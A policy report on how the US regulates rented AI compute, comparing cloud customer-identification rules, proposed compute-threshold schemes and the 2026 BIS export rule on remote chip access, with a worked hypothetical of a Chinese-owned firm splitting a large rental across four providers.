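# Designing a regulatory category for AI compute access between cloud customer checks and end-use verification

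## What lies between checking a cloud customer and verifying what they do?

Most companies that build large AI models do not own enough processing capacity, or compute, so they rent it over a network, usually from a cloud company. Two kinds of government rule affect the rental. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a company to establish and verify who its customer is. An export control restricts where advanced chips may go and what they may be used for, and it can require a licence before the chips move. Some important facts about a large rental fall outside both kinds of rule, above all how much compute the customer rents in total and what the customer does with it.

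### How AI compute is rented

AI hardware is expensive, and large operators run it more cheaply than small ones. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training advanced models requires data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few developers can afford to build. They call the companies that supply this capacity "compute providers".

A handful of American companies own most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the total. All but Meta rent part of their stock to other companies, as do specialists such as CoreWeave. The tenants include the best-known developers: Epoch AI's *AI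 Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and says that its cloud partners own virtually all of them. Anthropic is in the same position. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity. Epoch AI compares the 8-bit operations that a chip can perform on paper with the H100's 1,979 trillion a second.)

A cloud customer may rent one machine for an hour or most of a campus for years. Amazon's site in Indiana, which press reports describe as built for Anthropic, held some 700,000 of Amazon's own chips by the end of 2025. At either scale, the customer gets the right to log in and run software, and the provider keeps the chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) emphasizes how this differs from exporting chips. Nobody can recall a chip after export or control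 what its new owner does with it, whereas a provider can limit or cut off rented access at any time.

How much the customer controls depends on the layer of service. Mell and Grance (2011), in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, wrote the standard US account of the three layers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Simmon (2018), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, spelled out what separates them:

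- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gives the customer processing, storage and networks. The customer can run any software on them, including its own operating system.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) lets the customer build and run its own applications with tools that the provider supports. The provider manages the operating system and the machines.
- Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application. The customer uses it and can change little beyond a few settings.

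An IaaS customer rents bare machines and can train any model on them, a PaaS customer brings code and data to a managed training service, and a SaaS customer sends questions to a model someone else has trained. The distinction between IaaS and PaaS matters less than it seems. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on a pending US bill, points out that a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform. Heim and colleagues accordingly count IaaS and some PaaS as compute provision and leave out ready-made models.

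They also prefer "compute provider" to "cloud provider", because "cloud" names a business model. NIST's definition of a cloud service includes on-demand self-service and capacity that grows and shrinks quickly. A multi-year lease on an entire cluster fits that description poorly, so a rule written only for "cloud services" could lead to disputes about whether it covers the largest rentals.

A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it under its own contract, so the provider knows the reseller but may never learn whose software is running. It can be hard to say who the user is even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to them. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether to count that compute in the developer's total, and the choice may change its estimates by 10 to 25 per cent.

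### The two ends of the range

At the lighter end, a provider confirms that a customer is real and can pay. Providers do much of this as ordinary commercial practice, recording the customer's name, billing address, card details and the internet addresses from which they log in. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes some of it a legal duty. Banks work under such rules and must investigate riskier clients more closely, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the client. Egan and Heim found in 2023 that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI compute. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024 would create such a duty for foreign customers.

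At the stricter end, a government licenses a transfer. The exporter states what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, can then refuse the transfer, approve it, or approve it with conditions. After the transfer, end-use verification checks whether the declared user has the item and uses it for the declared purpose.

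This works better for physical chips than for remote access. According to IAPS, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has held in advisory opinions since 2009 that a cloud service is not an item it can control. Its licences apply to the hardware. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) keeps that approach, requiring a licence for chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Once someone can log in to a licensed chip, the licensing system again relies on a customer check. When BIS set terms in January 2026 for sending some advanced chips to China, the conditions in the Federal Register required the recipient to run know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

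Five facts matter about any large rental, and customer checks and end-use verification establish some of them better than others. The last column, which follows Heim and colleagues, lists what a provider can learn from its own records. The entries on licensing are partly inferred from how chip licences work.

| | Customer check | Licence and end-use check | Provider's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
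| Identity | Yes, if the documents are genuine | The parties named in the application | Names, cards, internet addresses |
| Ownership | Only if the rule asks for beneficial owners | Often, through the exporter's own inquiries | Whatever company details the customer gave |
| Quantity | No | Chips shipped, seldom each tenant's share | Chip type, number and hours, for billing |
| Purpose | At most the customer's word | The declared use | A declaration, if the provider asks for one |
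| Actual use | No | Where the chips are, rarely what ran on them | Probably whether it was training, but not the code or data |

The last column shows that customers can fake much of the identity data on which a KYC rule depends. Yet a customer check makes no use of billing data, which Heim and colleagues rate as very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Even when a provider has no idea what a job was, it can multiply the number of chips by the hours to find the most compute that the customer could have put into any single job.

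Evidence on actual use is weaker. Software trained on data about power draw, network traffic between machines and the load on each chip has told AI workloads of ten different designs apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues rightly do not rely on that figure. The researchers who tested the software mostly ran the workloads themselves, nobody was trying to disguise anything, and an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high for reports to a regulator. A provider would have to look at the customer's code and data to learn which data went into a model or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, but providers design their services so that they normally cannot see either.

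The present rules may miss about as much rented compute as smuggled compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be reaching 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely, which it says would raise China's compute by about 60 per cent. That percentage implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million, which appears to exclude smuggled chips. Including them would bring the increase closer to a third.

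Both numbers are uncertain, the rental one partly because no government collects the figures. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses rented compute unless it can look into the operations of the companies that rent it out. There is no comparable way to track smuggled chips. Rental providers already hold the figures in their billing systems, which is the best reason to think that a category between customer checks and end-use verification could be useful.

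### The compute-access regime

This report calls that category a compute-access regime, meaning a set of duties on large-scale compute rental that go beyond identifying the customer but stop short of licensing every use. No law or international agreement sets out such a regime, and no agency runs one. Its features have to come from existing rules on related subjects, pending bills, published proposals and the practice of other industries. At a minimum, it would need a legal basis, a definition of the rentals it covers, reporting duties, a right for someone to check the reports, and a body in charge.

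Heim and colleagues come closest to describing what lies between customer checks and end-use verification. They give compute providers four possible roles: securing their customers' models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers say, and enforcing rules by withholding service. They treat reporting to a government as separate, since a provider can keep records for years and hand them over only when the law requires it. A compute-access regime would draw mostly on record keeping and verification.

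In one proposed verification process, the provider would first list the hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train an advanced model. This list would probably be short. A customer who wants one of these configurations would go through a stricter identity check and declare what the machines are for. The provider would compare the declaration with usage data as the customer works and ask for an explanation if the two didn't match, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment. It would refer unresolved cases to the regulator. Customers renting smaller amounts would face no new checks.

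Private companies in other industries already have similar duties. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in set circumstances, and banks keep records and act against suspect transfers. A bank can see where the money went, while a compute provider can see how much work a customer runs but not its content. However, very few companies rent compute on the scale that concerns regulators, so a provider could look at each of them properly.

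The boundary with licensing is harder to draw than the boundary with KYC. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might withhold compute until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large training run. This is still a reporting duty, even though access to compute depends on it. It becomes licensing if the developer has to prove that the government has approved the run. A scheme goes beyond KYC as soon as a provider must record how much compute a customer uses and for what.

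Heim and colleagues do not present their paper as a finished policy blueprint. They concede that the information could be misused, and that AI work may move to countries with looser oversight unless many governments act together. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese access to US cloud services because American companies could lose market share while Chinese customers built their own capacity or rented elsewhere.

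### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company in Singapore, with a parent company in China, wants 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. It rents 8,000 from each of four providers. Two serve it from data centres in the United States, one from Malaysia and one from Japan.

The order totals about 69 million chip-hours, or 17 million with each provider. At $2 a chip-hour, roughly the rental price of an H100 in 2024, it would cost about $138 million. At their rated 8-bit speed, the chips would perform about 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ with each provider, though real training runs reach only part of the rated speed. It is unclear whether the four clusters would work on one model or on separate jobs, and the company has not yet told anyone what it wants them for.

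The scale of the Singapore company's order is realistic. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity outside China because they feared tighter US rules on remote use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, will use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British provider. If a GB300 counts the same as the slightly older GB200, which Epoch AI rates at 2.53 H100s, that deal covers about 15,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of the Singapore company's order.

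## What do customer-identification rules for cloud providers require, and where do they stop?

The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud companies find out who their foreign customers are. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer (KYC) rules for providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) traces the order to a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. The concern at the time was foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can get the records, as BIS explains in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

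In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to propose two more requirements. Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who train large AI models, and foreign resellers would have to identify their own customers. Like the earlier order, it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate certain foreign transactions in a declared emergency. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two orders' requirements in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024. The full text is in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

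### Who would have to check whom

The duties apply to any "United States person" that offers IaaS. The term covers companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. US resellers also count as providers. BIS left out foreign subsidiaries after companies argued that the 2021 order did not reach them. An American company that rents out chips in Tokyo through a branch would have to check its customers, while one that uses a Japanese subsidiary might not, though a subsidiary that resells its parent's machines probably counts as a foreign reseller. BIS expected the rule to affect between 25 and 1,837 providers, with the upper figure assuming that every telecommunications reseller in the country sells IaaS.

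The definition of the service follows the usual account of IaaS and covers everything from a free trial to a whole rented machine, with no minimum size. BIS also counts services that have little to do with AI, such as content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called the scope overbroad and complained that key terms lacked coherent definitions. For AI compute, the definition is too wide because a hobbyist abroad who wants a small server would go through the same basic procedure as a company renting 8,000 chips. It may also be too narrow, since it assumes that the customer controls the operating system, so a managed training platform may fall outside it.

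### What the provider would have to find out

Each provider would need a written customer identification programme suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account, it would have to establish whether the customer and all of the customer's beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rule asks nothing more. Otherwise the provider must collect at least:

- the legal or business name
- the address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
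- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to log in or manage the account, with dates and times

If the customer is a company, the provider must also record its country of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners. The provider then checks this information against documents or other evidence until it can form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The provider's own programme must specify when, if it can't form that belief, it will refuse the account, allow restricted or monitored use in the meantime, or close the account. It must keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

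The text that AGORA reproduces defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Because a parent company is not an individual, a provider could comply by recording the people who control a subsidiary without naming the parent. If no shareholder owns a quarter of the parent, the provider may end up recording only the names of a few executives. The export control that BIS issued in November 2026 uses a different test, which suits AI compute better. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), that test depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

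Foreign resellers would have to run their own identification programmes. The US provider would have to make sure they do, give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knows the reseller has not fixed a problem. But the provider would not have to collect the names of the reseller's customers.

Because the rule exempts Americans, an obvious way to evade it is to pose as one. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned BIS that bad actors could sign up through American front men, or invent an American identity and log in from a US internet address. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the think tank ITIF, cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts to enter American networks and stayed hidden for a long time. These objections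 concern hackers, who need only a few servers and can discard an identity afterwards. A fake identity is harder to maintain for a company that wants thousands of chips for months, because it has to pay tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiates with a sales team. A real American company fronting for a foreign one would be a more serious problem.

### Certification, exemptions and special measures

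Providers would certify their customer-identification programmes to the Commerce Department every year. They would report how they verify identities and detect abuse, how many customers they have, which foreign resellers they use, and how many foreign accounts they have failed to verify. They would not have to report the names of verified customers, which they would keep mainly so that law enforcement could request them later.

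A provider that ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. It would draw up a list of warning signs, watch for them and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or calling the police. Senior management or the board would have to approve the programme. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting the exemption, and could revoke it at any time. Joining an industry consortium for detecting abuse would count in the provider's favour. The Institute for Security and Technology saw more promise in these programmes than in the identity checks, particularly if providers worked together.

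The exemption is a poor fit for AI compute. The warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or anomalous account behaviour, indicate malicious cyber activity, and an ordinary training run needn't produce any of them. Exempt providers would still have to report foreign AI training and name the customer and its owners, so they would presumably have to collect the same identity data for their largest foreign accounts anyway.

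The rule also lets the Secretary impose "special measures" that forbid providers to open or maintain accounts for particular foreign persons, or for people in a particular foreign jurisdiction, or that set conditions on those accounts. The Secretary would first need reasonable grounds to find that the person has a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or that a significant number of people in the jurisdiction use or offer US services for such activity. Renting a large amount of compute is not one of the grounds. A measure would last for up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. BIS writes in its commentary that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but under the rule's text no provider would have to act for 180 days. Most AI training rentals would be well under way or finished by then.

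### The duty to report AI training

The AI part of the proposal goes beyond identification. A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction, or of the provider learning of it. It would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations in the training run, its start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protects the finished model from theft.

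"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in export law. A provider would count as knowing something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. The rule's examples show how far the duty would reach. An American cloud company that invests in a foreign start-up partly through compute credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would train such a model. If a training run began below the technical limits and grew past them, the duty would start at that point. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company, not the building's owner, would have to report.

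The rule does not set a numerical threshold for which models this duty covers. BIS planned to define them in later "interpretive rules", possibly by the amount of compute used in training. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training, on a cluster in a single data centre capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that fast needs about 50,500 Nvidia H100 chips running at their rated 8-bit speed. Without a threshold, a provider would have to judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, usually before the model existed.

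### Where the rule stands now

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. In June 2025 he amended the Obama order on which the 2021 order was based (Federal Register, 2025), but he did not end the emergency that Obama had declared in it.

Trump's 2021 order still directs BIS to write the identity checks, the exemption and the special measures. The reports on AI training and the explicit duty on foreign resellers came from Biden's order. BIS would probably need a new presidential order, or another legal basis, to bring back the reports. It is less clear whether BIS would need one for the reseller duty, because Trump's order already mentions "sub-lessees" and lets the Secretary restrict reseller accounts.

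There is no sign that BIS has finalised or withdrawn the proposal. AGORA still listed it as proposed in March 2025, two months after the revocation. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that logged each step of the White House's review of the rule from 2021 to January 2024, had recorded nothing further by May 2026, though that is only weak evidence. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is an export control on hardware and does not complete the older proposal. Delay would be consistent with the proposal's history, since by the blog's reckoning BIS proposed the identity checks two and a half years after the original deadline of July 2021.

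Executive Order 14110 only directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for American cloud providers, but the literature sometimes treats these duties as if they had come into force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, says the order imposed them. Providers' current checks are mostly for account security. Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives customers access to AI models, ties each request to an authenticated account and can log the account's activity. *Beyond Training* (2026) rightly distinguishes this from regulatory KYC, since a login shows which account made a request but not who owns the company behind it.

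### What carries over from banking

Blank Rome, a law firm, likens the customer identification programme to the information that banks keep on their clients, and much of the wording comes from bank regulation. US banks also need written procedures and a reasonable belief about who the customer is, and their usual ownership threshold is also 25 per cent. Bank rules are stricter in some respects. Banks must identify American customers as well as foreign ones, obtain an identification number such as a taxpayer or passport number, and keep identity records for five years after an account closes.

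The checks themselves should carry over fairly well from banking. Egan and Heim point out that a company large enough to rent advanced compute will already have given its bank the same documents. They also hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help expose shell companies, but the Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025.

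The analogy with bank rules doesn't extend to quantity. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, whoever the customer is. When customers began splitting deposits to stay below the limit, Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. All the reports go to one Treasury agency, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which can add them up. The cloud proposal has no comparable count of chips or operations per customer, and it doesn't forbid customers to split orders, apart from a clause about arrangements designed to evade special measures.

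Bank rules also rely on some transactions looking wrong. Compliance staff file suspicious-activity reports when money moves in ways the customer's business cannot explain. A large AI training run is usually legal and looks like good business to the provider. An identity check when the account is opened doesn't help much, because the customer can start with a small job and rent a hundred times as much computing power a year later. The proposed programme includes periodic checks that the customer's details are still accurate, but growth in usage does not trigger a new check.

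Banking rules also have international support, and nothing comparable exists for compute. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists the countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. A customer turned away by a bank in one country will often face similar questions in another.

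The early history of the bank rules is discouraging. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. BIS did propose heavier fines of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. For one of the Singapore company's four orders, worth about $35 million, the maximum would be about $69 million.

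### Schemes designed for large-scale compute

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers check only customers whose total compute passes a threshold. They suggested setting it at the amount that developers used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and wanted the government and industry to revise it regularly. Providers would track each customer's chip-hours, issue warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without having passed the checks.

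Those checks go well beyond the BIS proposal. The provider would identify the customer's directors, board members and beneficial owners, and record their dates of birth and government identification numbers. It would ask for a high-level description of what the compute is for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets it to. It would also watch for usage that doesn't fit the description, such as signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models. The provider would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The profile might include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models need.

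Egan and Heim saw the 2021 executive order as a possible basis for a tiered scheme, with light checks on everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. They thought most users would be far below or far above the threshold, so few cases would be close. A tiered scheme seems better than the single tier BIS went on to propose, because it would spare most customers the thorough checks and put the cost on companies that can afford it.

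Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify when the provider cannot look at the customer's data, though the number, type and networking of the chips give some indication. Customers might also divide a project among several providers. Providers could share information to catch this, but competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, so the two ask the government for guidance or legislation. They do not address compute used to run finished models. Later writers have kept the basic design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes that providers log all access under verified identities and refuse above-threshold compute to unverified customers, and that regulators inspect the logs.

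California's legislature passed a related scheme in Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Most of the bill dealt with developers of large models, but one section applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", defined as networked machines capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For repeat customers, it would have had to validate the information and repeat the assessment each time. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

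Under the California section, operators would have had to ask American and foreign customers the same questions, which would have removed the reason for using an American front. Operators would also have had to ask about the customer's purpose, while BIS proposed only to collect what the provider happened to know about training. Senate Bill 53, the narrower AI law that Newsom signed in 2025, has no equivalent section.

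### The Singapore company's four orders

If BIS had finalised its rule as proposed, and the two providers serving the Singapore company from the United States were American, both would have to identify it as a foreign customer. They would learn its name and address, how it pays, who its individual beneficial owners are, and where its staff log in from. If the engineers were in China, the login addresses might show it, unless they connected through a machine somewhere else. The Chinese parent company might or might not appear in the file. The providers in Malaysia and Japan would have the same duties if they were American companies or branches of one, but none if they were local companies renting out their own chips.

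None of the four would have to ask what the chips are for. A provider would have to report if it had reason to believe that the company was training a large enough model, but the threshold is missing, so this example uses the stopgap of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. The formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) counts only the share of the rated speed that the customer actually used. At 40 per cent, a plausible figure for training, each order comes to about 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or half the limit, and the four together come to about 2 × 10²⁶, or twice the limit. A cautious provider might report anyway, since at full rated speed its share would just exceed 10²⁶, but it would not know that three other companies were supplying the rest.

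BIS would not notice either, because the annual certificates contain no customer names. An official would have to suspect the company already and ask each provider for its records. The providers could hardly compare their records with each other, because the rule restricts sharing customer records with third parties. Its exception for threat information would be difficult to apply to a customer whose only unusual feature is a large order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the same gap in provider records generally, since each provider's records cover only its own customers.

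The California bill would not have covered the orders either. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, and each order costs only about $35 million. The limits for modifying an existing large model were lower, and one order might have met those. Because of how the bill defined a cluster, the section also would not have applied to a data centre with fewer than about 50,500 networked H100s.

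Egan and Heim's scheme does better if its threshold is set at the level of GPT-4's training, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Each of the four orders would pass that threshold, and an American provider would have to examine the company's ownership and ask about its plans. The link to China would probably lead to a report. With reports from two or more providers, the Commerce Department could begin to add up the total, although it would hear from the Malaysian and Japanese providers only if their governments had joined the scheme. A higher threshold would lose this advantage, and Egan and Heim expected the threshold to change as training methods and society's defences did. To judge what the computing was for, the department would have only the company's own description and whatever the pattern of usage suggested. If the company wrote that it was training a translation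 model, the providers could check that it was probably training a model, but not what kind.

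## What do export controls now require when chips are used remotely?

Although the customer-identification rule has not changed since 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put an export rule on remote access to advanced chips into force on 19 November 2026. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Because this is an "interim final rule", companies must already comply, even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

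BIS had been studying these rentals for some months. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the bureau was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia hardware abroad, after a Chinese model called Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

### How an end-use control works

Most export licence requirements depend on what an item is and where it is going. BIS lists controlled items by their technical specifications, and exporters must apply for a licence to send a listed item to a restricted country. End-use controls depend instead on what the exporter knows about the user or the use. For example, a machine tool that could otherwise be sent to a country without a licence needs one if the seller knows the buyer will use it to make missiles. Export law defines "knowledge" broadly, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

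BIS can also trigger an end-use control by writing to a company directly. IAPS describes a recent letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send two of its AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users. Anthropic shut off access, although IAPS considers it unclear whether those controls cover people who use a model over a network and never receive a copy.

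US rules on chips apply long after the first sale. They cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and "transfers (in-country)", which include a change of use or user within a single foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad with US technology. A Japanese company that bought its servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer can therefore need a US licence for what it does with them in Osaka.

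### The licence for overseas data centres

The November rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing a "significant" volume of compute to certain customers. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5, the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, has more than 20 members, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

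Under the text of the rule, the requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes the restricted data centres as being in the embargoed countries. The requirement also covers indirect access, so it still applies if a Chinese customer goes through a reseller.

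If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator must get the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. The firm adds that suppliers cannot use the *de minimis* exemption, which normally frees foreign-made products containing only a little controlled American content. American chips therefore remain covered by the rule even when they are built into a foreign server.

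Data centres that were already serving these customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Many will be in the middle of long contracts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

The headquarters test is older than the November rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) describes BIS guidance that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The November rule also requires a licence when such a company only rents the chips.

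Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS presumes it will refuse exports to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, but it will consider applications from data centres that rent to the same companies case by case. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Tokyo may therefore have a better chance of renting a cluster than of buying one. This makes some sense, since BIS can attach conditions to a licence and the provider can cut off a tenant, but the outcome will depend on how BIS uses its discretion.

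### When compute becomes "significant"

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Renting 758 H100s costs roughly $13 million a year at $2 a chip-hour.

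BIS's figure is low compared with earlier proposals. President Biden's 2023 order and California's vetoed bill both dealt with clusters about 67 times as large. BIS justifies the figure by the risk that compute on this scale could train or run models useful for weapons, espionage or cyberattacks.

TPP measures computing capacity but not how long a customer uses it. A customer renting 8,000 H100s for a week uses about 1.3 million chip-hours and is far above the threshold, while one renting 700 for a year uses 6.1 million and is below it. Assuming 8-bit training at 40 per cent of the rated speed, a customer just under the limit could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, which is close to outside estimates for training GPT-4. Leading developers now use far more, and few would want to wait a year, but the calculation shows why a rule about the quantity of computing might count chip-hours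 as well as chips.

BIS adds up capacity within one data centre or across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and to consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. It regards the threshold and how capacity is added up as key subjects for public comment.

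Whether a provider needs a licence also depends on whether BIS combines different customers' compute. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute for "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) refers to compute for "an entity". Suppose a cloud provider's linked sites serve 100 Chinese-owned businesses, each renting eight H100s for routine work. If BIS counts their compute together, the provider is over the limit and needs a licence, but if it counts each customer separately, none of them comes near the limit.

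### What companies have to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects "robust due diligence" from data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories, including inquiries into any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. For AI compute, asking about ownership and control is more useful than the check in the 2024 customer-identification proposal, which could miss a corporate parent. A data centre now has to trace each customer's ownership to the ultimate parent and find out where that parent is based. It also has to monitor how much capacity it supplies to customers owned or controlled from the listed countries, since a new tenant or a larger order can take it over the limit.

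A company that successfully conceals its parent could still gain access. If the provider made reasonable inquiries and found nothing suspicious, it may lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

BIS has excluded "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, because it does not see the same threat in them. The exclusion spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it makes the licence requirement depend on what the customer runs, which is hard for providers to verify. ByteDance and Alibaba both have huge recommendation businesses, and according to the Carnegie Endowment both have also trained large language models in Southeast Asian data centres. A cluster could rank videos one month and train a language model the next. The operator would then need a licence, but it might have only the customer's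 word for how the cluster was being used. Usage data could help, but it may not distinguish the two kinds of work, since both can keep many AI chips busy for long periods.

### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be diverted elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

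Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipments are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and according to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption is commercially important because the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But it applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American company in Malaysia still needs the data-centre licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer.

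These reports are the closest thing in current US law to a regular account of where AI compute is building up overseas. But they are based on shipments, so they would be a poor way to find out who later rents the chips.

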